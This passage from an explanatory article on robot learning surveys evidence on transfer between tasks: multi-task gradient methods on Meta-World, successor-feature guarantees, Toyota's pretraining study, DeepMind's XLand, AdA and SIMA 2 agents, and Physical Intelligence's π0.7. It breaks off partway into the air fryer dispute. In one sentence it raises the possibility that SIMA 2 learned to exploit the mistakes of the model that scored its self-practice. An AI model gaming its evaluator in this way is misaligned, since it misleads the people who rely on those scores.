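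They did not run PCGrad, and on gradient projection they rely on a 2022 study by Kurin and colleagues, which found no significant advantage over joint training with good regularisation (standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its data too closely). A newer gradient method, ConicGrad, did beat joint training. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports that it achieved an average success rate of 89% on the ten Meta-World tasks, higher than PCGrad and every other multi-task method in its comparison. Ten separate networks, each trained on one task, reached 90%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so ConicGrad seems to have removed nearly all the interference. Training the tasks together had the advantage of needing one network instead of ten, but it did not raise the average success rate above that of separate training, so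 on average the tasks did not help each other.

Gradient methods are therefore still useful when the network is small or the tasks are badly balanced, but there is little reason to choose them over a larger, well-tuned plain network. They also require more computation. With 50 tasks, PCGrad must compute 50 separate gradients at each step and check 1,225 pairs of them for conflict.

Tasks can also interfere when they share a training schedule. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines two Meta-World tasks, pushing an object and placing one on a shelf. Shelf-placing is so hard to discover by trial and error that the robot has to begin some attempts with the object already in its gripper. Training then moves the starting point back towards the real beginning in five stages. When both tasks followed one shared schedule, pushing reached 84% success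 and shelf-placing 0%, and longer training did not help. When a controller adjusted the starting points separately, based on success so far, pushing reached 74% and shelf-placing 62%. In a follow-up with nine stages and only two training runs, the shared schedule also solved both tasks, so the conflict may have come more from the size of the stages than from the tasks themselves.

These results concern tasks in the training set. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, also covers algorithms that train on 10 or 45 tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. It reports that they performed modestly on new tasks and better when only the details of one task varied, such as the position of the goal. Success rates from different Meta-World papers may not be comparable, since the benchmark has had two versions of its reward functions and older results often come from the earlier one.

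### A guarantee when only the reward changes

For one kind of new task, mathematics can limit how badly a robot will do before it has practised at all. The robot, the objects and the physics must stay the same, and only the reward may change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward at each step as a weighted sum of measurable features:

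*r* = *φ* · *w*

Suppose a simulated robot clears a table. The features *φ* record whether it has just put away a cup or a plate, and the reward weights *w*, which are part of the task and not the neural network, give the points for each. The robot has learned one policy for a task that rewards only cups, *w* = (1, 0), and another for one that rewards only plates, *w* = (0, 1).

For each policy, the robot also learns successor features, written *ψ*. They predict how much of each feature it will collect if it takes a given action now and follows that policy afterwards, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then *Q* = *ψ* · *w*. A new task changes only *w*, so the robot can calculate the value of its old policies on that task without trying them.

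Suppose reaching left and then following the cup policy has *ψ* = (5, 1), and reaching right and then following the plate policy has *ψ* = (1, 4). In a new task, a cup is worth 1 point and a plate 2. Reaching left is worth 5 + 2 = 7 and reaching right is worth 1 + 8 = 9, so the robot reaches right. This rule, called generalised policy improvement, picks the action with the highest value under any of the known policies. The robot repeats the calculation at every step, so it can switch policies within one attempt and do better than either policy could alone.

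If the predictions are exact, Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse on the new task than any of the old ones. Harmful interference is impossible in this idealised case because the robot keeps its policies separate and only compares them. They also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy for the new task:

*Q*(best) − *Q*(combined) ≤ (2 / (1 − *γ*)) × (*φ*max · min‖*w* − *w*ⱼ‖ + *ε*)

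Here *γ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and *φ*max is the largest size of the feature vector. The term min‖*w* − *w*ⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task's reward weights to those of the nearest known task, and *ε* is the largest error in the predicted values. The robot can lose at most an amount proportional to the distance from the most similar task it has solved, plus a term for prediction errors.

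The bound weakens as the tasks grow further apart because the same behaviour earns different rewards on each. The rewards can differ by up to *φ*max‖*w* − *w*ⱼ‖ at each step, and by up to 1/(1 − *γ*) times that amount over a whole attempt. The bound counts this total difference twice because the old policy may earn that much less on the new task than on the old one, while the best policy for the new task may earn that much more there than on the old one.

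With *γ* = 0.9, *φ*max = 1, reward weights of length 1 and no prediction errors, total reward lies between −10 and 10. At a distance of 0.1, the robot loses at most 2. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20, which is the whole range, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though the robot may still do well.

The method can work even where the bound is useless. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four of 12 targets, and its performance also improved on the eight it never practised. Each task's reward weights were 1 for its own target and 0 for the other 11, so every pair of tasks was the same distance apart (√2). The bound was therefore the same whether a test target was right beside a training target or on the far side. The features also made the test easier, because from the start they included the distance to all 12 targets.

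The team also tested a navigation problem in which the objects' values changed 250 times. Their method earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier technique for reusing policies, including when it had to learn the features from data. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to new tasks whose rewards are not an exact weighted sum of the features.

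Neither version covers a heavier drawer or a longer arm, because these change what happens when the robot moves. Most current robot models also learn by imitation and have no reward function to compare, so experiments are needed to find out whether other tasks help them.

### Pretraining tested on real robots

The best-controlled evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team pretrained a policy for two-armed robots on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, with about 545 hours from the institute's own collection of 532 tasks and the rest from public datasets. The team then fine-tuned the policy on one task at a time and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task's demonstrations. Both policies include an image network pretrained on internet pictures,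 so the comparison isolates the effect of pretraining on other robot data.

The person scoring a real-world attempt did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The policies took turns in random order from the same starting arrangement, which the operator restored by matching the camera view to a stored picture. Each policy made 50 real-world attempts per task and condition, or about 200 in simulation. Other staff rechecked roughly 27% of the real-world attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

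The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned multi-task policy did better by a statistically significant margin. "Changed conditions" include different lighting, camera positions or object colours. "New" tasks were absent from pretraining, but both policies were trained on demonstrations of them, so these are not zero-shot tests.

| Tasks and conditions | Better success rate | Better task progress |
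|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tasks, real robot | 2 of 3 | not reported |
| Pretraining tasks, simulation | 3 of 16 | not reported |
| Pretraining tasks, simulation, changed conditions | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| New long tasks, real robot | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New long tasks, simulation | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New long tasks, simulation, changed conditions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

On most other tasks, the test did not show a difference between the two policies. When the team pooled results across tasks, the fine-tuned policy was better in each of these settings. The new real-world tasks were demanding. In one, the robot had to core an apple, unsheathe a knife, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away.

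The team estimates that pretraining reduced the data needed by a factor of three to five overall. For setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than the single-task policy trained on all of them. Across the five long simulated tasks, the pretrained policy matched single-task training with less than 30% of the data.

Without fine-tuning, the benefit mostly disappeared. On tasks from its training set, the pretrained policy was about as good as the single-task policies in simulation and worse on the real robot under normal conditions. The team suspects that its small language component was part of the cause, since the policy sometimes began a task it hadn't been given. Fine-tuning removes this problem because the policy then has only one task to do. There were also two cases of apparent negative transfer, both in simulation. Under normal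 conditions, the fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, significantly worse than the single-task policy. In nearly half of its attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. Under changed conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly worse at taking plates from a rack and stacking them on the table, and the team found no systematic fault that explained this.

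Blind testing does not remove every source of error. The team did not repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs, and it later discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller simulated test suggested that the error had, if anything, made the pretrained policy perform worse. The team also warns that many robotics papers use too few trials to distinguish effects of this size from noise.

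The team repeated the pretraining with a quarter, half, and all of the institute's own tasks, and with all of them plus the public data, to see how the benefit depends on the amount of pretraining. With 15% of the demonstrations for a new task, each increase improved task progress significantly. Fewer tasks also meant fewer hours of data, so this test, unlike the data-removal test on π0.7, can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

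### When task data is plentiful

If an engineer can collect thousands of demonstrations of one task, pretraining may no longer be worthwhile. The robotics company Skild AI wrote in its August 2026 post *Introducing S1* that research has shown policies trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model when the task data is large and varied enough, a finding it credits to Oh and colleagues.

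The June 2026 version of their paper, *FACTR 2*, does not contain that comparison. It describes a way to estimate contact forces on cheap robot arms without force sensors. The team trained policies on five assembly and tidying tasks, with 250 demonstrations and 20 test attempts for each. All the policies learned their actions from scratch, and none of the baselines was a pretrained robot model. One baseline uses a training objective from a VLA, but the team applied it to the same untrained policy.

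Training from scratch can work well with a moderate amount of data. In these results, the best version averaged between 77% and 93% task progress on each of the five tasks. The way developers use the data also matters a lot. On a belt-assembly task, progress rose from 43% to 77% when training sampled more often from the last second before the robot touched something. A study that compares pretraining with a carelessly trained single-task policy could therefore overstate the value of pretraining.

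Skild AI's own data on plentiful demonstrations do not settle the question. Its language-prompted policy reached 86% success on new tasks after fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations, but that policy had already been pretrained. The company also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells a model that learns from a single video instead of through fine-tuning.

The Toyota study offers better evidence for a weaker conclusion: more task data reduced the value of extra pretraining, but single-task policies trained from scratch did not catch up. Adding the public datasets to pretraining made a consistent, significant difference when the team fine-tuned on 0%, 15% or 50% of the available demonstrations, but the team does not report one at 100%. It concludes that less pretraining "might suffice" when task data is abundant. Even with all the demonstrations, though, the single-task policies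 made significantly less progress on the long simulated tasks than the pretrained policy. They may overtake it with more data, and would probably do so sooner on short tasks under fixed conditions, where they have less left to learn.

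## Reinforcement learning over many simulated tasks

People have to record demonstrations one at a time, but a computer can generate billions of simulated tasks. A policy trained on that many tasks can't earn much reward by memorising solutions. It earns more by exploring, finding out what the current task requires and repeating what worked, and this approach can also succeed on tasks outside the training set.

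### Why variety can reward exploration

Suppose a simulated robot enters a room with three objects. One pair combines into a prize, and any other pair vanishes until the next attempt. The correct pair varies by room, and the robot gets six attempts in each. The table shows the robot's chance of success under three policies.

| Policy | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempts 3 to 6 | Expected successes |
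|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised the answer for this room | 100% | 100% | 100% each | 6 |
| Always tries the same pair | 33% | 33% | 33% each | 2 |
| Tries a new pair after each failure, then repeats what worked | 33% | 67% | 100% each | 5 |

If training covers only ten rooms, memorising their answers earns the most reward. With billions of rooms, the network can't store all the answers. A policy that has memorised a share *s* of the rooms and always tries the same pair in the others averages 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*) successes per room. A policy that explores averages five, so it earns more reward when *s* is below three quarters. It also averages five in rooms it has never entered, while the memorising policy drops to two.

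This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning. It maximises the total reward over all attempts at a task, averaged over many tasks. The policy's input includes what happened in earlier attempts, so the policy adapts to a new task by in-context learning, using the robot's own experience as the example.

The argument explains why training on 10 or 45 Meta-World tasks might give only modest results on new ones, because a network can easily memorise that many tasks. However, it assumes that the new task rewards the same kind of exploration as the old ones.

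### XLand: choosing tasks from a vast supply

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the idea in XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world (the terrain and starting positions), a goal for each player, and policies to control the other players. A goal combines simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". Goals can have up to three alternatives of three relations each, drawn from about 200 relations, which makes more than 10³⁷ different two-player games possible. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games.

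The agent receives its own goal and images from its player's viewpoint, but not the other players' goals. It earns one point for every time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 points in two minutes. The points affect only training and are not part of its input, so it has to recognise success from the images.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training software filtered them:

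1. It generated a random task and discarded it if it was too close to one reserved for testing.
2. The agent attempted the task ten times, and so did a policy that moved at random.
3. The software kept the task only if the random policy scored poorly, the agent reliably did better, and the agent rarely achieved a high score.
4. The agent trained on the tasks that passed. Several agents trained in parallel, and copies of the better ones replaced the worse ones, with small changes to the thresholds used in step 3.

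DeepMind repeated this process for five generations, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In the first two, agents earned reward for meeting their goal, undoing it, and meeting it again, which encouraged them to move things around. The filter mattered a great deal because a large supply of tasks is not enough if most of them teach the agent nothing. In one experiment, the score that agents reached on at least 90% of tasks fell by about 65% when the filter was removed.

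### What the 2021 agents could do

The main test used 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different policies for the other players, or 11,746 tasks in total. Without any practice on these tasks, the final agent scored at least one point out of 900 in 95% of them, which is a lenient standard. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that people could not solve them either. The agent's median score was 112% of that achieved by the best mixture of previously trained agents.

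DeepMind also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek. Many of them contained situations that the task generator produced rarely or never. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although every training world had a way up. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. This resembles the exploration that the argument predicts, but Stooke and colleagues suggest that throwing things may simply be what the agent does when no learned solution applies.

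On some tasks, the agent never scored. When the target was on the far side of a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there, because it had trained only in worlds where it could escape from anywhere. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, and when it had to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player would follow it anywhere.

To measure learning speed as well, the team fine-tuned the agent on some of the hand-designed tasks. It scored 39% of the maximum before fine-tuning and 77% after 100 million steps of practice. An agent that started from random weights scored 9% after the same amount of practice. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead the other player to the right floor.

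DeepMind said this fine-tuning needed little computing, about 30 minutes. At XLand's normal speed, however, its 100 million steps would take about 154 days of continuous play. A real robot can't run faster than real time, so fine-tuning of this kind is only practical in simulation or on many robots at once.

### AdA: memory that lasts between attempts

DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent or AdA, needs far less practice on a new task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand about how objects react to one another. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace both. XLand can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent can discover it only by experiment.

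Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory of its observations, actions and rewards. During training, AdA got between one and six attempts at each task. The team tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 attempts at each and no change to its weights.

On its first attempt at a task, AdA did about as well as an agent trained with only one attempt per task. With more attempts, its score rose on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest gain on the second attempt. By the eighth, it did nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. One hand-designed task, Wrong Pair Disappears, resembles the example of the three objects. AdA tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then collected the right objects more efficiently in later attempts.

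Whether an agent could adapt to these tasks depended on the design of its memory. A transformer, which can access individual past moments, adapted best, while a standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, could not adapt. When AdA was trained with at most six attempts per task, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts, together with a longer memory, let it keep improving for considerably longer.

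Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training networks of two sizes on each of two pools of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network, probably because it could memorise more of the smaller pool. This is good evidence that variety caused the improvement, because the team changed only the pool in each comparison. However, they did only one training run per condition, and the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

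On 30 hand-designed tasks, people and AdA improved at a similar rate over repeated attempts. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They still solved some tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using one object to move another. That situation almost never arises in XLand, so AdA had little opportunity to learn this skill.

AdA could also use demonstrations, though it had never received any in training. When another agent demonstrated the task during the first attempt, AdA scored higher on later attempts than it did without a demonstration, but lower than the demonstrator.

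### SIMA 2: unfamiliar video games

XLand has simple shapes and goals written in a formal code. SIMA 2, a more recent system from Google DeepMind, plays commercial video games and follows instructions in ordinary language. It receives the images on the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. The SIMA Team (2025) started with Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. They trained it mainly on recordings of people playing seven games and using three research simulators, then with RL on tasks in those same environments.

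The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games that were not in its game training. One was ASKA, a survival game about a Viking village, and the other was Minecraft, where the test covered 50 kinds of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10% in both games. In Minecraft, it succeeded at 26 of the 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1.

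People with no experience of these games succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The 19% is a success rate on a smaller selection of tasks, so it can't be compared with the count of 26 kinds of task. ASKA is the better test of transfer because Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft, which appears all over the internet, whereas ASKA only went on sale in June 2024.

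Much of this transfer may come from Gemini rather than from practice on many games. SIMA 1, which was trained on games but did not use Gemini, did poorly in both new games. Without game training, Gemini succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts in the ten training environments (7.0% for the larger Pro version). Both Gemini and game training therefore seem necessary. How much RL contributed is unclear, because SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in base model, data and training method.

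Those tests were zero-shot, but in a separate experiment SIMA 2 practised in ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it initially reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter, but after several rounds it passed them all. Its average score also exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the same model scored both the training attempts and the results, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. There is better evidence from a trial where a person gave the improved version instructions for advancing through the game. It got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

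Practice also transferred to new scenes. The team used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive video worlds, to create realistic city scenes for training and natural landscapes for testing. After practising in the cities, SIMA 2 did better on most of the landscape tasks, which mainly involved finding an object and walking to it.

Game training made SIMA 2 worse at some tasks outside the games. In relative terms, it scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The team calls this a minor regression, but it is a clear case of negative transfer and could matter for a robot that relies on the model's general knowledge to plan.

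### Control tasks with different bodies

SIMA 2 uses the same keyboard and mouse everywhere, but robots differ in the number and arrangement of their joints. Newt, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns control tasks with many different bodies. It is a world model that predicts the results of possible actions and compares them before choosing one. It also receives a description of the task in words. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses Newt's benchmark, MMBench, describes it as 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games.

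These 200 tasks are far fewer than XLand's billions, but they differ more from one another. Success on them does not demonstrate transfer, because the policy practises all 200. A 2026 successor, MMBench2, allows a stricter test. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes it as 427 hours of recorded attempts at 210 tasks, with 200 for pretraining and ten reserved for testing transfer. MMBench2 represents every action as 16 numbers and marks those that a given body doesn't use, so that one model can handle bodies with between one and 16 controls.

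A held-out task can still be very similar to the training tasks. In *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a world model trains on 18 Meta-World tasks and then learns nine others. Each task combines a verb and an object, and each of the nine either recombines familiar ones or adds one unfamiliar part, such as a coffee button. The experiment measures faster learning, not zero-shot success, because the model also practises the new tasks. It can practise each one for up to 250,000 steps, close to the average of about 280,000 for each training task, although most of the new tasks needed far fewer.

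### From simulated tasks to real robots

In all these experiments, the new tasks share much with the old ones. XLand's players always move the same way, its objects have similar physical properties, and its goals use the same set of relations. Meta-World's tasks also share their physics, and every action consists of four numbers, as *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) describes. A policy trained to place a cube on an orange floor can already steer, carry objects and interpret the goal when it first has to place a pyramid there.

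A household robot must handle cloth, liquids and grains of rice, which behave differently from rigid blocks, and most chores have no formula that defines success. Exploration is also riskier. AdA could try the wrong pair of objects with little consequence, because its world reset within 40 seconds, but a robot that experiments with a glass may break it. The 2021 agent's falls into the chasm show what can happen when training never includes irreversible mistakes.

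Adapting through memory is still promising for real robots because it is fast. Even at 40 seconds each, AdA's 13 attempts take less than nine minutes, while fine-tuning the earlier agent took 154 days of play. The long training, more than a century of play for AdA, can take place entirely in simulation.

*LocoFormer* (2025) applies this approach to walking, including on real robots. It trains a single policy to control many robot bodies, using RL in simulation on a large, automatically generated range of tasks. At first, the policy lacks precise information about the robot it controls, much as AdA lacks information about a hidden rule, but its memory of recent movements helps fill the gap. If a leg moves less than usual after a given command, for example, the leg may be heavier or its motor weaker, and the policy can adjust its next commands. Training on many simulated bodies may also help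 the policy control a real one, because the differences between simulation and reality resemble the differences between the simulated bodies.

LocoFormer's success is evidence that adaptation learned in simulation can work on real machines. Because only the robot's body changes, it is not evidence that a walking robot could learn to pour rice. Training LocoFormer also takes far more computation than training a policy for one robot. Its developers had to hand-design the rules that generate the training tasks, and they expect this to be hard in general. They suggest that language models or other sources built on web data could generate the tasks instead.

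## New tasks from language instructions and web knowledge

The easiest way to give a robot a new task is to describe it in words, since nobody has to record a demonstration or write a reward function. But an instruction contains little information about how to move. "Scoop rice into the rice cooker" specifies the goal and the objects, but not the angle of the scoop or when to tip it.

A VLA with no recordings of this task can still attempt it. Pretraining on images and text helps it match the words "rice" and "cooker" to the objects in the camera image. Robot recordings of other tasks, such as scooping coffee beans, supply movements that may work here. The model uses the instruction to choose a movement and the object to use it on, and a series of instructions sets the order of the steps. Each part can fail separately. The robot may pick the wrong container, tip the scoop too early, or ignore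 the instruction and do what its training data usually showed in a similar kitchen.

### New concepts and new motions

This approach began with Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls the announcement the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the language model that could do many tasks without separate training for each.

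Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *GigaBrain-0.7* that RT-2 represents actions as tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. The model predicts the few tokens for a gripper movement one after another, as it would predict the next words of a sentence. Because the same weights handle words, pictures and movements, knowledge from the internet can influence where the gripper goes.

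Web knowledge helps mainly with new concepts. Suppose the robot data cover picking up cups and sponges, and the internet data include many pictures of whisks. The robot may then pick up a whisk at the first attempt, because the motion hardly changes. Whisking an egg requires a new motion, and the internet's many descriptions and videos of it don't include the commands a robot arm would need. Ai and colleagues similarly write that earlier robot models could reach for objects whose names were new to them but rarely managed new tasks.

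Predicting one token at a time is also slow when a robot needs many commands. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, or 700 for one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Many newer models, including π0.7, therefore use an action expert to produce whole chunks of commands.

Adding an action expert risks negative transfer, because training it could overwrite what the larger network learned from the internet. SIMA 2 similarly lost some of its ability in mathematics and science. π0.7 blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the larger network. That network instead learns about movement from compressed action tokens, and its training also includes questions about pictures and other tasks that don't involve a robot. GigaBrain-0.7, a model from another company, reduces the action expert's gradients instead of blocking them.

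### What π0.7 receives besides the instruction

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, has about 5 billion weights. The larger of its two networks started as Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Two other models can supply parts of its input while the robot works. A planner with nearly the same architecture writes the next step in words, and an image generator with 14 billion weights draws what the cameras should show once that step is complete. A robot that uses all three therefore depends on more than 20 billion weights. The image generator alone occupies four data-centre processors and takes 1.25 seconds for each set of pictures, during which the robot keeps moving.

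The company's previous models received a short text with each task. The table shows the prompt for π0.7, with vegetable peeling as the example.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Setting in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | a person chooses it |
| Current step | "pick up the peeler" | from the planner or a person |
| Goal images | up to three pictures of the scene after the step | optional; new ones for each step and at least every 4 seconds |
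| Speed | total length of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds) | shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task |
| Quality | 5 | always 5, the highest score |
| Mistake | no | always no |
| Control mode | joints | joints or gripper |

Goal images can convey details that a short text leaves out. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, while a picture can show the gripper around it. Goal images also give the robot a second source of web knowledge, because the image generator was separately pretrained on internet pictures and also learned from videos of people. During π0.7's training, most goal images were real frames from later in the same recording. The team added generated ones so that the policy would learn to tolerate the generator's errors.

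Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, which lets the policy work with whatever parts are available. Only 25% of the examples include goal images, and 30% of those omit the text of the current step. The labels for speed, quality and mistakes are all missing from 15% of the examples, and each is independently missing from 5% of the rest, so about 73% of examples have all three. Goal images are also kept rare because they make training much easier. With them, the network only has to work out which movement connects two pictures.

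Random omission also makes it possible to strengthen the effect of the labels. At each refinement pass, the software computes the next adjustment to the movement with and without them, then exaggerates the difference:

guided adjustment = with labels + *β* × (with labels − without labels)

For example, if the adjustment to one joint is 2.0 degrees with the labels and 1.5 degrees without them, *β* = 1.3 gives 2.0 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 2.65 degrees. Ai and colleagues used values of *β* between 1.3 and 2.2 for tasks that need dexterity.

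### Why labels make poor recordings useful

Imitation learning copies mistakes as well as skill. Suppose that in 100 similar recordings, the operator grasps a shirt collar properly 70 times and misses it 30 times. A policy that reproduces these data perfectly will miss about 30% of the time, because it learns the mixture:

*p*(*a* | *o*) = 0.7 × *p*(*a* | *o*, good) + 0.3 × *p*(*a* | *o*, poor)

Developers can throw away the 30 poor recordings, but those may contain crumpled shirts or unusual positions that the good ones lack. If each recording has a quality label, the policy can learn good and poor behaviour separately. The developers then ask only for the good behaviour, and the policy still learns about shirts, cameras and arms from the poor recordings. For π0.7, people scored the quality of each recording and marked the segments with mistakes, and the speed label came from the recording's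 length.

Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. The models with labels improved with every increase in data, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, while adding data could make the models without labels worse.

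The labels also helped π0.7 learn from recordings of the company's earlier models, including specialists trained with RL on one task each. π0.7 roughly matched these specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. When the team removed either the labels or the recordings of earlier models, it did worse, mainly in how many tasks it completed per hour. All of these tasks were in the training data, so the evidence that labels help with new tasks is less direct. The labels let developers use more varied data, which may help with new tasks.

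### Instructions that go against habit

A policy can score well on familiar tasks without using the instruction. If every recording of a dirty table shows someone putting dishes in a bin for washing and rubbish in the trash, the policy can predict the next movement from the image alone.

Ai and colleagues therefore tested reversed tasks. In one, they told the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. In another, they told it to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although their recordings for this task only showed the move from fridge to microwave. π0.7 did much better on both than π0.5 and π0.6. Goal images were critical to its success on the microwave task, apparently because the image generator could produce an image of the plate in the fridge when the policy could not infer the reversed task from text alone.

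The reversed tasks require few new motions, since the robot already opens both doors and carries plates. They test whether an instruction can override the behavior the robot has learned for a scene, as it must for any untrained task in a familiar scene.

In tests that varied the wording, all three models followed plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better than the two earlier models when asked to pick up the object for eating soup, or the fruit on the largest plate. Goal images improved its results again. The team also gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed considerably more of them than the earlier models did. These results are mostly evidence that π0.7 can handle new concepts and scenes, where the web knowledge of the policy and the image generator can help most.

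### Short tasks without robot data

Some tests did require unfamiliar actions, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. The team had deliberately collected no robot data for any of these tasks, but π0.7 could often do them from a single instruction. Goal images made little difference here, so the text was apparently specific enough.

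The data probably still included related movements. Physical Intelligence also tests its robots on scooping coffee beans into a grinder, and someone who can do that needs only a few changes to scoop rice.

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on untrained tasks and untrained combinations of task and robot, such as folding shirts on a robot that had no folding data. The failure rate on new tasks was therefore more than twice that on many familiar ones. The 60% to 80% figure can't be compared with π0.5's 24% on AGNOSTOS, because the company chose its own tasks and compared π0.7 mainly with its own models.

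The data-removal test (ablation) described earlier used some of these short tasks, and removing the most varied 20% of the robot data worsened performance on every one. The loss of variety could explain this. But the most varied data may also have contained the recordings closest to the test tasks, since a collection of many unusual chores is more likely to include wiping an odd object or pressing something down. In that case, the policy may have lost a few especially relevant examples rather than a general ability to combine skills. To separate these explanations, the team would have to remove only the recordings most similar to each test task and keep the rest.

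Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, made a stronger claim to TechCrunch, in an article that BusinessGhana reprinted as *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. He said that once a model starts to remix what it has learned, its capabilities grow "more than linearly" with the amount of data. The experiments in the π0.7 paper do not test this. The only experiment that compared several dataset sizes used laundry folding, a familiar task, and the ablation removed data only once in each condition.

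### Coaching a robot through a longer task

A single instruction was not enough for tasks with several stages. Ai and colleagues chose three kitchen tasks that could take up to five minutes: loading an air fryer with a sweet potato, emptying an air fryer onto a plate, and toasting half a bagel. Toasting the bagel involved seven scored steps, from opening the toaster oven to putting the toast on a plate.

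For these tasks, a person watched the robot work and coached it with one short instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer", then "pick up the sweet potato". π0.7 responded much better to coaching than the earlier models, which often failed to follow the individual steps. It did even better with goal images.

The team then trained the planner on records of the coaching sessions, which paired camera images with the coach's instruction at each point. The planner learned to write the next instruction itself, given the overall task, the current images and the steps so far. On five untrained tasks, for which nobody had recorded any arm movements, π0.7 performed about as well with the planner as with a live coach.

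The coach decides what the robot should do next and can respond to a slip, so a coached success is evidence that the policy can carry out short steps with an unfamiliar appliance, but not that it could have planned them. With the trained planner, the robot works alone and its movements are still new, but the planner has learned their order from examples of the task. This is a weaker result than zero-shot success on the whole task, but it is a useful way to teach a robot because talking it through a task takes less equipment than steering both of its arms.

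### The air fryer dispute

The air fryer became the best-known and most disputed example of what π0.7 can do. Told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with coaching, and with the trained planner it worked without a coach.

The company then searched the training data to find out where the robot had learned about air fryers. On their web page, Ai and colleagues list two recordings of one of the company's robots closing an air fryer in a home, and material from DROID, an open collection of recordings of a Franka robot arm. They describe these as quite different from what the robot did in the test. They think its knowledge probably came from a combination of robot data and internet pretraining.

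The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes how different the training examples are from the sweet potato task. In the company's own video of the DROID material, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside. The article calls this structurally very close to loading a sweet potato and compares the overlap to contamination in tests of language models.

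The objection is easier to judge step by step. The company gave one point for each of the four steps below.

| Step | Closest recording identified |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | none listed, but picking up objects is common in robot data |
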